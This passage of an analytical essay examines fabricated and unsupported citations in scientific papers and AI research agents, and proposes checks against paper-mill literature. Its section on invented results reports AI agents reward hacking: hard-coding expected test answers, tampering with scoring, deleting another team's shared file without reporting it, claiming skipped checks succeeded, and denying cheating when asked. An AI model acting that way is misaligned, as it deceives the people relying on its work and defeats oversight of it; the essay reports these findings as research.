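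Zhao and colleagues estimate the number of fabricated references in a month by multiplying the total number of references by the increase in the missing share. For PubMed Central in August 2025, that increase was 0.27%, which gives about 8,140 fabricated references among some 3 million. The rate was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that the four collections together had 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, but they projected the last four months from the earlier trend.

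They consider this a conservative estimate, and their method does miss some fabrications. It excludes references without a title, and it accepts a work as real if Google Scholar lists it with at least three citations. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses a nonexistent paper with 43 citations there, which would pass. He also points out that such ghost references existed before language models, so the comparison with 2022 is needed. The method could also overcount if an AI tool rewords the title of a real paper while tidying a reference list, because the search may not recognise the new title.

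Topaz's own audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found far fewer fabricated references. According to Tay, his team counted 4,046 among 97.1 million references in PubMed Central, or about one in 24,000. Zhao's estimate for that archive in August 2025 alone is twice as large. The *Lancet* team relied on PubMed's identification numbers, so it may have missed invented references that had no number. Its count also covers a longer period, with many papers from before the steepest rise. The true figure for biomedicine is uncertain, but both audits found an increase. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate in the *Lancet* study rose more than twelvefold from 2023, and that the fabrications often appeared in review articles, which can influence clinical guidelines.

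The audits also agree that affected papers usually contain only a few fabricated references. Topaz's team found an average of about 1.4 per affected paper. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were missing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were missing rose by only 0.1. Authors who accept an AI tool's mix of real and invented references without checking them would produce this pattern, but so would a paper mill that drafts with the same tools. We therefore can't tell from the pattern alone whether the cause is carelessness or fraud.

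Fabricated references were more common in papers with more signs of AI writing, which supports the view that language models are the cause. Some of the names in these references are invented, but the real researchers they name had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references. A reviewer who skims the list will therefore often see a familiar name, which can make the fabricated references look convincing.

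People who cite nonexistent works tend to be newcomers. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers without nonexistent citations. By 2025 the gap had largely closed, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models may be helping inexperienced or sloppy researchers write in bulk. The comparison is weak because it sets an author's total output before 2023 against output in 2025 alone. A young researcher who has always published as many papers a year as an older colleague would show the same pattern without having sped up.

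### Past the moderators and reviewers

ArXiv's moderators reject some manuscripts before they appear online. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 of these and estimate that by August 2025 about 2.2% of their references were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so the higher rate shows that fabricated references tend to come with other weaknesses. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through. These figures don't measure how well a systematic reference check would work.

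Journals also removed few of the fabricated references. The team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with missing references, and estimates that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This figure covers only papers that journals accepted. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with a missing reference, 3,992 had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings by December 2025. Editors may have rejected some of the others because of their references, though many were probably still under review. Among journals in PubMed Central, the most influential tenth had clearly lower rates of fabricated references and the least influential tenth clearly higher ones, but there was no steady trend between them.

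Reviewers sometimes notice AI-generated references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) mention in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that reviewers at the machine-learning conference ICLR found them in a paper with co-authors from Tsinghua University, which led to its withdrawal. In December 2025, a professor at the University of Hong Kong resigned as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references.

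*Cureus* retracted a paper that cited preprints about bixonimania, an invented disease. The preprints existed, so looking up every cited title would not have caught the problem.

### Do newer models still invent references?

Zhao's data end in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then using GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent citations. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reports that the best current models invent none or almost none.

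The two Stanford researchers retested 50 well-known findings about language models, including this one, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to the results by release date, and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Twenty-two findings had expired, including the one about citations, and another 17 had weakened. Some models can still behave in the old way after a finding has expired. Invented facts in niche subjects were among the problems that had only weakened, which matters for research because much of it is niche.

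*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained one, and only 31.8% were right in every detail checked. Even when the cited paper existed, the models tended to get its first author right and make up the others.

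The choice of models probably explains some of the disagreement. When a developer had models of several sizes, the smallest always produced the fewest verifiable references, so an average over five models depends heavily on which five they are. Researchers who use the best models should now see few fabricated references in a literature review, but those who use small models may still see many.

The 26-model study also found that when a model fabricates a reference, it usually invents a new one rather than repeating a fabrication already in print. So if a nonexistent paper has dozens of citations, people or search tools have probably copied it from one reference list to the next. Better models won't remove those entries, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of them in Google Scholar, where a careful author might check a reference.

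### Links that lead nowhere

A system that searches the web should have less need to invent sources, because it can cite the pages it has opened. Rao and colleagues tested this with links from ten such systems, all from 2025 or earlier. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page.

By this measure, each system invented between 3% and 13% of its links. The worst was the deep research mode of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave about 113 links per question, around 15 of them invented. OpenAI's deep research mode also gave many links but invented only 3.5% of them, so the number of links alone doesn't explain the problem. Rao and colleagues think OpenAI's system may be restricted to pages it has visited. They describe their rates as lower bounds, although a genuine page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

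They then built a small program, urlhealth, that runs the same check automatically. Three models used it while answering 435 questions and could replace any link that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, but most of those links worked in an ordinary browser.

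This repairs dead links effectively and with little effort. But a paper mill can use it as easily as an honest author can, and a working link may still lead to the wrong source.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, measured how often that happens in biomedicine. The test uses unsettled research questions, so an agent can't simply reproduce a known answer and its source. Agents could search PubMed, a clinical trials registry and eight other databases for up to ten rounds before answering. Jeong audited 4,863 citations from GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, three models with publicly available weights.

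Over 99% of the citations led to a real record, but 15.9% of those records did not support the claim. For instance, one answer about mRNA vaccines stated that efficacy against COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed number it gave belonged to an eye study that does not mention vaccines.

Language models judged the citations, mostly from the cited paper's title and abstract. GLM-5.1 produced the 15.9% figure, while Claude Opus 4.7 judged nearly the same citations and put the share at 10.6%. Reading only abstracts doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since a check of 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%. But a small check by people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did, and medical experts have not yet checked them. Even at 10.6%, citations to the wrong paper outnumbered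 those that led to no paper by more than ten to one.

The rate also varied by model. It was 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 and 20.2% for Qwen3.6. Jeong had a language model write reference answers for the benchmark, and about 74% of the citations checked in those answers did not support their claims, although nearly all led to real papers. The audit included no agent from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so it can't show whether the strongest models make this mistake as often.

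Some of these errors may be made-up identifiers that happen to match real papers. PubMed numbers its records almost consecutively, so a number that a model makes up will usually belong to some paper. Clinical trial registration numbers have much larger gaps, and most of the identifiers that GLM-5.1 invented were trial numbers. The agents also had many chances to cite from memory, because on one harder set of questions GLM-5.1 used no search tool 65% of the time and DeepSeek-V4 used none 62% of the time.

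The change from nonexistent references to real ones that don't support the claim resembles the change from tortured phrases to fluent fakes. In both cases, better language models removed errors that a simple search could find and left errors that people can notice only by reading and understanding the text. But a mill's fluent paper is as worthless as its garbled one, whereas a real citation at least gives the reader something to look up, and GLM-5.1 judged 84% of the real papers to support the claim fully or in part. Jeong's audit also doesn't show that unsupported citations have become more common. Earlier models may have produced just as many, which attracted less attention when half of the references didn't exist.

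Human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims, and the audit didn't include human-written papers for comparison. Zhao and colleagues believe such citations are already more common than fabricated ones. They didn't try to count citations that don't support the claim, because no reliable method exists for doing so across millions of papers.

### Results that nobody obtained

Invented results are even harder to count, because a paper that contains them may have perfect references. Language models can write such papers on request, as GPT-4o did for the test of TAB-AUDIT. It is less clear how often an agent invents results when its user wants honest work. The closest evidence comes from tests of cheating, or "reward hacking", in which an agent makes a task look finished without doing what the user wanted.

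*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports that agents sometimes write the expected answers into a program so that it passes its automated tests. The scientific equivalent would be an analysis script that prints the expected number instead of calculating it.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams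 shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Among Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

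These rates don't measure the share of AI-written papers with invented results. Deleting another team's file is a different kind of misconduct, and Gray Swan keeps its tasks private, so outsiders can't tell how many resemble research. The differences between models are more informative. Someone who knows only that an AI agent carried out a study can't tell whether that agent cheats in about one in a hundred runs or in more than half.

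*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by Kunvar Thaman, tests shortcuts that are closer to scientific work. In its multi-step tasks, an agent can skip a verification step or infer the answer from incidental information that comes with the task instead of working it out. An agent that skips a check and then reports that the check succeeded has invented a result. Among 13 models from four developers, the cheating rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Most of these models are older than Gray Swan's, and the tasks differ, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

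It is hard to say whether a cheating agent is careless or deceptive. In 72% of the cheating episodes in Thaman's tests, the model wrote out a justification, and Thaman thinks models often treat such shortcuts as legitimate problem-solving. That looks more like bad judgement than an attempt to mislead. But Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

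Such denials could mislead a journal that asks authors to explain a suspicious result. An author who used an agent in good faith may ask it what happened and unknowingly pass on a false answer.

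## Which checks could protect a research agent's reading and writing?

Zhu's team tried two defences against misleading documents, one before an agent started its research and one after it finished, but false conclusions still got through. They therefore also want checks during the work, whenever new evidence enters the agent's notes. The paper-mill record suggests what these checks could look for.

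Each step of a research agent's work allows a different check. Suppose someone asks an agent whether suppressing SNHG1, the molecule that Cackowski and Zielske studied, slows the growth of prostate cancer. The agent searches for papers, decides which to use, takes claims from them, weighs the evidence and writes an answer, which people may still be using years later.

| Step | Check | Detection method it borrows | Basis |
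|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Look for criticism and failed experiments as well as support | Surveys showing which fields attract mills | Inference |
| Admission | Look up retractions, PubPeer comments and Screener flags | Publishers' screening of manuscripts | Working software for retractions; the rest is inference |
| Extraction | Take each claim from one paper and keep the passage | Checks on numbers and gene sequences | Single-paper extracts tested; number checks are inference |
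| Weighing | Count papers with a likely common source once | Image matching, co-author networks, adverts | Inference |
| Writing | Check that each source exists and supports its claim | Audits of reference lists | Tested, but not on mill papers |
| After release | Compare the sources with new retractions | The Screener's check for retracted references | Working software; the rest is inference |

### Searching for papers and admitting them

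An agent may miss the one paper that refutes all the others. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that research agents found on a topic with those that experts had cited. The best of seven agents found 21% of the experts' papers. Three newer agents found at most 25%, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers.

Negative results are especially easy to miss. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that authors are less likely to mention them in a title or abstract, where most searches look. A search for SNHG1 and tumour growth will therefore over-represent papers that report an effect. The agent could run a second set of searches for failed replications, retraction notices and critical comments. It could also look up how many papers on the topic have been retracted, for a rough idea of the base rate. These checks take a few extra queries, and they can't find failed experiments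 that were never published.

An agent tends to treat any document its search returns as legitimate. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* makes this point about irrelevant documents, which an agent has "no principled way to discount", and it applies at least as well to fabricated ones. Each paper should therefore pass a separate check before the agent uses it.

The simplest admission check is to look up whether a journal has retracted the paper. The agent shouldn't rely on its model's memory for this. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. Depending on the model, they wrongly answered that 82% to 88% of the papers had not been retracted. When a model did recognise a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason.

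The data for a proper lookup are free. Crossref, the organisation that registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for most journal articles, acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and opened it to everyone. At the time, Crossref's own records, which came from publishers, held about 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch's held about 43,000, according to Information Today's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation says that staff update the data every working day and record the reason for each retraction. Coverage of expressions of concern is less complete.

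Some agents can already use these data. PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers, runs a retraction check when it collects a paper's details, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PaperQA2* page. ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for scientific agents, includes one that takes a paper's DOI and returns any retraction, correction or expression of concern. The tool needs a valid DOI and returns an error if Crossref has no record of it or doesn't respond in time. If the lookup fails, an agent should treat the paper as unchecked, because the failure is no evidence that the paper is sound.

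Even a perfect retraction lookup would admit most mill papers, because journals never retract them. PubPeer comments and Screener flags cover some of the rest but take more work to use. Somebody has to read the PubPeer discussion, since a comment may be trivial or the authors may have answered it. Where fake papers are rare, most flags are wrong. An agent with the full text could search for tortured phrases itself with almost no extra work. Searching for reused images is harder because it requires a large collection of published images, and the biggest collections belong to commercial services.

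### One paper at a time

Many research agents consist of several agents that pass text to one another. Some search, others summarise the results, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three such systems to find where each began. An error could be a claim that the agent's input didn't support, or a supported claim with missing or incomplete citations.

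Agents that worked on a single document made far fewer errors than those that combined several. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of passages copied from one document were faulty, compared with 62% of sentences in summaries of everything a search had returned and 71% of sentences in the research notes. Part of this gap comes from the test, because a copied passage could fail only by losing its context. But a second system, MS-Agent, rewrote single documents in its own words and made errors in 0.9% of sentences. A third, TrajectoryKit, did the same job with a smaller model and made errors in 14.9%.

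These rates are approximate because a language model judged the sentences, and it matched human labels on only 76% of a sample of 50. The difference between one document and many is too large for the model's errors to explain. An agent reading about SNHG1 should therefore take each claim from a single paper and store the exact passage with it.

The team tested this idea by giving AI-Q's orchestrator the copied passages instead of the research notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that were correct rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Just telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information improved the first measure about as much. The test used only 50 questions, and the standard errors on the first measure were around four percentage points, so the improvement on that measure is uncertain.

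When an agent extracts a paper's averages, sample sizes and p-values, it can also check them with GRIM and statcheck in a fraction of a second. For a gene knockdown experiment, it can look up the sequences, as Seek & Blastn does, though a person would have to confirm any mismatch. The idea that these checks would help an agent is an inference from how well they work on published papers.

The agent may also need a reason to read past the abstract. *DRNOISE* (2026) kept a task, its truthful records and the search tool the same, and added one plausible document that directly stated a wrong answer. Agents didn't consistently consult and reconcile the underlying records when that document was available. It might help to require the agent to find the figure or table behind each claim before accepting it, but fabricated papers have figures and tables too, so this rule would only help the agent repeat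 accurately what a paper reports.

### Five papers or one mill?

Suppose the agent has found five papers reporting that suppressing SNHG1 slows tumour growth. Before reading them, it gave the claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Assume that an honest laboratory would report the effect with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.2 if it isn't. Each paper then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the five papers are independent, they multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises them to 27 to 1, or a 96% chance that the claim is true.

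Now allow a 10% chance that one mill wrote all five papers. A mill doesn't do the experiment, so assume that it would produce such a set half the time whether or not the effect is real. The probability of finding these five papers is then

- if the effect is real: 0.9 × 0.6⁵ + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.120
- if it is not: 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.050

A small suspicion removes nearly all the value of the five papers' agreement, which now multiplies the odds by only about 2.4 and raises the chance that the claim is true from 10% to 21%.

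This happens because five honest laboratories would all report the effect only 8% of the time, even if it is real. When all five papers report it, the chance that a mill wrote them therefore rises from 10% to 87%. On the same assumptions, two papers that both report the effect would multiply the odds that it is real by 4.3, making them better evidence than five.

The result depends on the inputs, which are invented for illustration. With a 1% chance of a single mill, the five papers would multiply the odds by about 15, and the claim would have a 63% chance of being true. The calculation also assumes that honest laboratories publish their negative results. Many don't, so honest papers agree completely more than 8% of the time, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Chauhan estimates that about 92% of published psychology papers report success, although only about 36% of the findings in a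 well-known sample of 100 could be replicated.

An agent can recover much of the lost value by finding out which papers are independent. If it established that two of the five came from real laboratories with no common source, those two alone would multiply the odds by 9 and raise the chance to 50%.

Nearly every method for linking papers to a mill could help a research agent weigh evidence. The agent could look for shared images, the same wrong gene sequence, sentences from one template, or authors in the same suspicious network, and then count the linked papers as one piece of evidence. This comparison needs full texts and figures, and it will miss a mill that writes and illustrates each paper afresh. Using these links to weigh evidence is an inference from the paper-mill record, where investigators have used them to find suspects.

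Honest papers can also share a source. Six papers that test the same link in the NHANES health survey are much closer to one result than to six. AI systems may add to this false agreement through what Chauhan calls "replication laundering", a loop in which one system's claim becomes another's evidence and later appears to be a confirmation. This could happen without any fraudulent papers, though Chauhan has no direct evidence that it has.

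*VeriTrace* (2026) describes an agent that scores the quality of each source and records disagreements between sources. Recording disagreements would help if an honest laboratory had published a contrary result on SNHG1, but not if all the available papers came from one mill and agreed.

### Tracing each claim in the answer

The finished answer may contain dozens of claims, and readers need to know what supports each one. A log of the agent's searches and commands doesn't show this. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. It tried to make training more energy-efficient. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation, and its paper still presented this as better efficiency. The log recorded what had run, but independent evaluators had to spend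 hours working out how the system had reached the wrong conclusion.

Rasheed's team proposes claim-level auditing, in which the agent builds a graph as it works. Some points in the graph are passages from sources, others are steps of reasoning, and the last are the claims in the report. Each link has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting link also has a strength between 0 and 1. For the SNHG1 question, a reader could start from the sentence about tumour growth and follow the links back to the exact passages for and against it. Four measures describe how well this works:

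- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations where the source really implies the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

The aim is to make checking a report much easier than producing it. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a made-up case of four sources and three claims, in which adding the graph raises coverage from 0.33 to 1 and soundness from 0.25 to 1. They didn't test the proposal on a working agent. Contradiction transparency may be hard to measure, because someone first has to find all the conflicts.

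The larger gap in guarding against mills is that none of the four measures scores how reliable a source is, though Rasheed's team wants the graph to record it. If a mill paper clearly reports that SNHG1 drives tumour growth, an agent that cites it for that claim gets full marks for coverage and soundness. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability.

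An agent that does its own analysis also needs a record of how it calculated its numbers. *VeriGraph* (2026) links each number in a report to the calculation that produced it, so a reviewer can check one suspicious percentage without searching the whole log. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compared a finished report with its code, settings and results and found no substantive mismatch. The audit covered only those comparisons and didn't replace a separate audit of the claims. Either method could expose a number that no calculation produced, but wouldn't reveal that the input data were invented.

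### How often do cited sources support the claim?

Source-attribution tests of existing systems measure something close to provenance soundness. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search and research systems in August 2025. They split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.

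Among the deep research modes, accuracy ranged from 50% for Gemini's to 79% for GPT-5's. GPT-5's ordinary web search mode scored 31%. The share of relevant statements with no support in any listed source varied even more, from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 54% for Gemini's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. A language model decided whether a source supported a statement, and its decisions correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62). The team also left out about 15% of the links because it couldn't retrieve the pages.

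Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models in *Cited but Not Verified*. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported the cited facts only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees pages on the right topic will therefore overestimate how often the citations support the facts.

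Onweller's team also varied how many times two models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed just as relevant. The team thinks the models mixed up facts from different pages as the amount of material grew.

The method may make the problem look worse than it is because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. It also checks each source separately, so a correct sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail on both. An earlier test that Rao and colleagues cite found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's deep research system and 94% for Claude with search. The true rates are uncertain, and current models may do better.

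If the decline with more searching is real, two of the checks conflict. An agent has to search widely to find criticism and independent evidence, but each additional source would make it more likely to attribute a fact to the wrong source. Taking claims from one paper at a time may reduce this conflict, since the agent would write from stored passages instead of many full pages. Hirsch's results with copied passages suggest this, though the team didn't vary the amount of searching.

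Checking whether sources support claims is feasible but takes many comparisons. DeepTRACE compared statements with sources about 80,000 times for 2,727 answers, or around 30 times per answer. An agent could run the same check on its own draft and remove or rewrite whatever fails, but because the judge is so unreliable, the agent would also remove some correct statements.

Checking that a reference exists takes less work. A program can test links, as Rao's urlhealth does, or look up bibliographic details. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, compared each reference with records in the scholarly databases Crossref and Semantic Scholar. They scored each reference by how closely its title (weighted 60%), authors (20%), year (15%) and journal or conference (5%) matched a record. They classified references scoring at least 0.85 as real, those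 below 0.60 as fabricated, and those in between as unresolved.

In a hand-checked sample of 100 references, 31 of the 32 that the program accepted were real, and 29 of the 33 that it classified as fabricated were. The program left the other 35 unresolved, and 16 of those were fabricated. The older models in this test had no search tools and produced many bad references, so an agent that cites papers it has opened will probably leave fewer cases unresolved. The agent should still treat an unresolved reference as a failure until someone has found the paper.

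### After the answer is out

Journals usually take more than two years to retract a paper, so even an answer that was properly checked when an agent wrote it may rely on papers that are later retracted. If the agent stores the DOI of every source, a program can check them against the Retraction Watch data daily at almost no cost. For existing reports, *Package {retraction}* describes free software that extracts references from Word files, PDFs and other formats and checks them for retractions. If a reference has no usable identifier, the software looks for a similar title, which can produce a wrong match.

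A match doesn't show whether the answer has to change. *ProvenAI* (2026) sorts the documents an agent retrieved by whether the answer cited them and whether it depended on them. If the answer cited a retracted SNHG1 paper only as background, a note may be enough, but if the conclusion depended on the paper, the agent should redo the analysis without it. The method can also identify a document that influenced the answer but isn't in its references.

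Rechecking can find only papers that someone eventually retracts or flags, and journals will probably retract only about a quarter of suspected mill papers. It also requires a way to reach people who have already read the answer. A company that runs a research agent could notify its users, but it can't correct a paragraph that someone has copied into a grant application.

### Exclude the paper or trust it less?

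An agent that finds a warning about a paper can exclude the paper or give it less weight. Exclusion is simple, and it prevents a large number of flagged papers from adding up to a large influence. But it also discards sound papers. An agent that excluded every paper the *BMJ* classifier flagged would lose more than a third of the cancer research from China, which has a large share of the world's patients. Nobody has measured how many of those flags are wrong.

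The five-paper example can show how much evidence a research agent loses by excluding flagged papers. An honest paper in that example multiplied the odds by 3, while an excluded paper leaves them unchanged. Suppose, as before, that a detector's flags are right 27% of the time in a field where 2% of papers are fake. If a fake reports the effect half the time regardless of the truth, a flagged paper still multiplies the odds by about 2, so excluding it wastes real evidence. In a field where half the papers are fake, as Byrne believes of noncoding RNA in cancer, a paper flagged by the same detector multiplies the odds by only 1.04. The SNHG1 papers belong to that field, so excluding the flagged ones would lose almost no evidence.

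If an agent only gives each flagged paper less weight, a mill can overcome the reduction by publishing more papers. Ten papers that each double the odds that a claim is true will together multiply those odds by about 1,000, even if all ten come from one mill. The agent must therefore also group papers that may share a source.

A duplicated image or a wrong sequence is much better evidence of fabrication than the authors' countries, because it concerns the paper itself. The Retraction Watch data list those countries, and they have some predictive value because mills have more customers in some countries than in others. But using country as a check would penalise an honest physician for other people's fraud, and it could bias the answer if a disease or treatment differs between populations. Mills could also get around it by recruiting a co-author from a trusted country.

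Letting a language model decide what to exclude would be worse, because an agent that excluded every paper its model flagged would lose most of the literature. When Thelwall prompted the three models to check published articles for "clear errors" in their methods, they flagged between 58% and nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and journal. A manual check of 30 articles found only two where the criticism seemed plausible.

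Chauhan proposes an untested score that would favour labelling retracted work over excluding it. The score starts at 1 and subtracts the share of supporting citations that refer to retracted work without a warning, so an agent can discuss a retracted paper without losing points if it mentions the retraction. Chauhan expects that an agent citing widely would often score about 0.998 anyway, because retractions are rare, so the score is useful mainly on topics with a lot of fraud. It also doesn't penalise an agent for ignoring sound papers.

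The paper-mill record supports treating different warnings differently. An agent could stop using a retracted paper as support but still list it with the stated reason for retraction, so readers can see whether the problem was the data or the authorship. If a paper has only a flag or an unanswered PubPeer comment, the agent could keep it, label it, and give less weight to the whole group of papers it belongs to. This approach is an inference and has not been tested.

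### The same filter everywhere

People who read the same literature make different mistakes. One may distrust a journal that another admires, and a third may have tried a paper's experiment. But if thousands of agents use the same model and the same list of bad papers, they will all miss the same fakes.

Thelwall's test gives some idea of how much models' errors can overlap. The best of the three models recognised 29 of the 161 retracted papers. If their errors had been unrelated, the three together should have recognised about 63, but they recognised only 36, so asking a second model added little. The models came from different companies, but they had probably been trained on much of the same text, and some retractions are better known than others.

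Databases can overlap in the same way. *Package {retraction}* lets users check several sources, but according to its documentation, one of them, OpenAlex, gets its retraction data from Retraction Watch. The Problematic Paper Screener also uses Retraction Watch data. An agent that finds no warning in any of the three has not made three independent checks, because a retraction that Retraction Watch missed may be absent from all of them.

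A fault in a shared source can also affect everyone who uses it at once. On 29 May 2026, Crossref reported delays in updating retractions and other records in its API, according to Pingoru's *Crossref incident* (2026). A delay of a day or two matters little when retractions take years. An unnoticed fault lasting months would be more serious, so an agent should store the date of the data it used along with the result.

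Paper mills would benefit most if research agents shared the same filter. A mill could test each manuscript against it before submission and revise the text until it passed, which would get the paper past all of those agents. Using several different filters makes this harder, but an agent would have to combine their flags into one estimate to avoid excluding too many sound papers.

Developers could also have experts examine a random sample of the papers that agents accept. Almost all the evidence on detectors comes from papers that somebody already suspected, so nobody knows how many fakes the detectors miss. If experts examined 300 randomly chosen accepted papers and found no fakes, the true share of fakes among accepted papers would probably be below 1%, provided the experts can recognise a fake. To judge a well-made paper on SNHG1, they might have to ask the authors for their original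 records or repeat the experiment.

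## Is better detection enough, or must authors show that the work was done?

An expert who asks for original records is looking for evidence outside the paper rather than faults in it. Some people who study paper mills think authors should routinely have to supply these records. Others would put more effort into screening manuscripts or removing the reasons people buy papers. These approaches are compatible, and people mostly disagree about which can achieve the most.

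### Screening by publishers together

The publishers' association STM favours better screening, shared through its Integrity Hub. The best argument for this is that publishers can reject suspicious manuscripts now, without waiting for a health ministry to change how it promotes doctors. Sharing also reveals what no single publisher can see, such as the same manuscript under review at two publishers.

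The main objection to relying on detection is that people find ways to evade it, so the work of screening never ends. Steinn Sigurðsson, the scientific director of the preprint site arXiv, told CERN Courier (2026) that there is no lack of possible tools. He said testing them and building them into a working system is hard because each is useful only for a short time, as AI tools change and users react to arXiv's measures.

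Another objection is that many publishers earn a fee from each paper they accept. *Reformation of science publishing*, which sets out the Stockholm Declaration of November 2025, proposes that sleuths and monitoring organisations that take no money from publishers do the detecting. They would put public "fraud tags" on fake articles, the mills that make them and the journals that print them. The declaration calls for validated markers, but few detectors are accurate enough for public accusations. With the rule that Sabel's team tested on biomedical papers, only one flag in three was correct.

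### Asking authors for the evidence

Since 2014, *PLOS Medicine* has required authors to publish all the data needed to replicate their findings. In their September 2025 editorial, Lumbard and Routledge reject the common statement that data are "available on request" and increasingly see it as a warning sign, especially when a study has an improbable sample size or poorly described methods. Published data can also be tested later with methods that don't exist yet, just as the first list of tortured phrases exposed papers already in print.

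The obvious weakness is that data can be forged, since software can now generate a realistic dataset. Checking data also can't reveal every kind of fraud. PLOS applies the same policy to *PLOS ONE*, but it didn't stop a group of editors there from accepting one another's papers, which even a perfect dataset would not have exposed.

Lumbard and Routledge say that transparency is "not a panacea", and the requirement is also harder on some honest authors than on others. Privacy law may forbid a hospital to publish patients' records, so Lumbard and Routledge allow exceptions if authors explain the restriction and tell readers how to request access. A mill can claim the same exception for patients who don't exist. Preparing and storing data also takes money and staff, and the editorial asks funders and institutions to pay for this, particularly in poorer settings. Until they do, a strict rule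 could be more likely to exclude a small hospital's real study than a mill's invented one.

### Removing the reason to buy

Reese Richardson, who helped collect the adverts in *BuyTheBy*, would rather change the incentives that create buyers. A physician who needs a paper for a promotion can buy another if a journal rejects the first. If the hospital drops the requirement, the physician no longer needs to buy one, however good the fakes are. This would also discourage trivial papers that contain no fraud.

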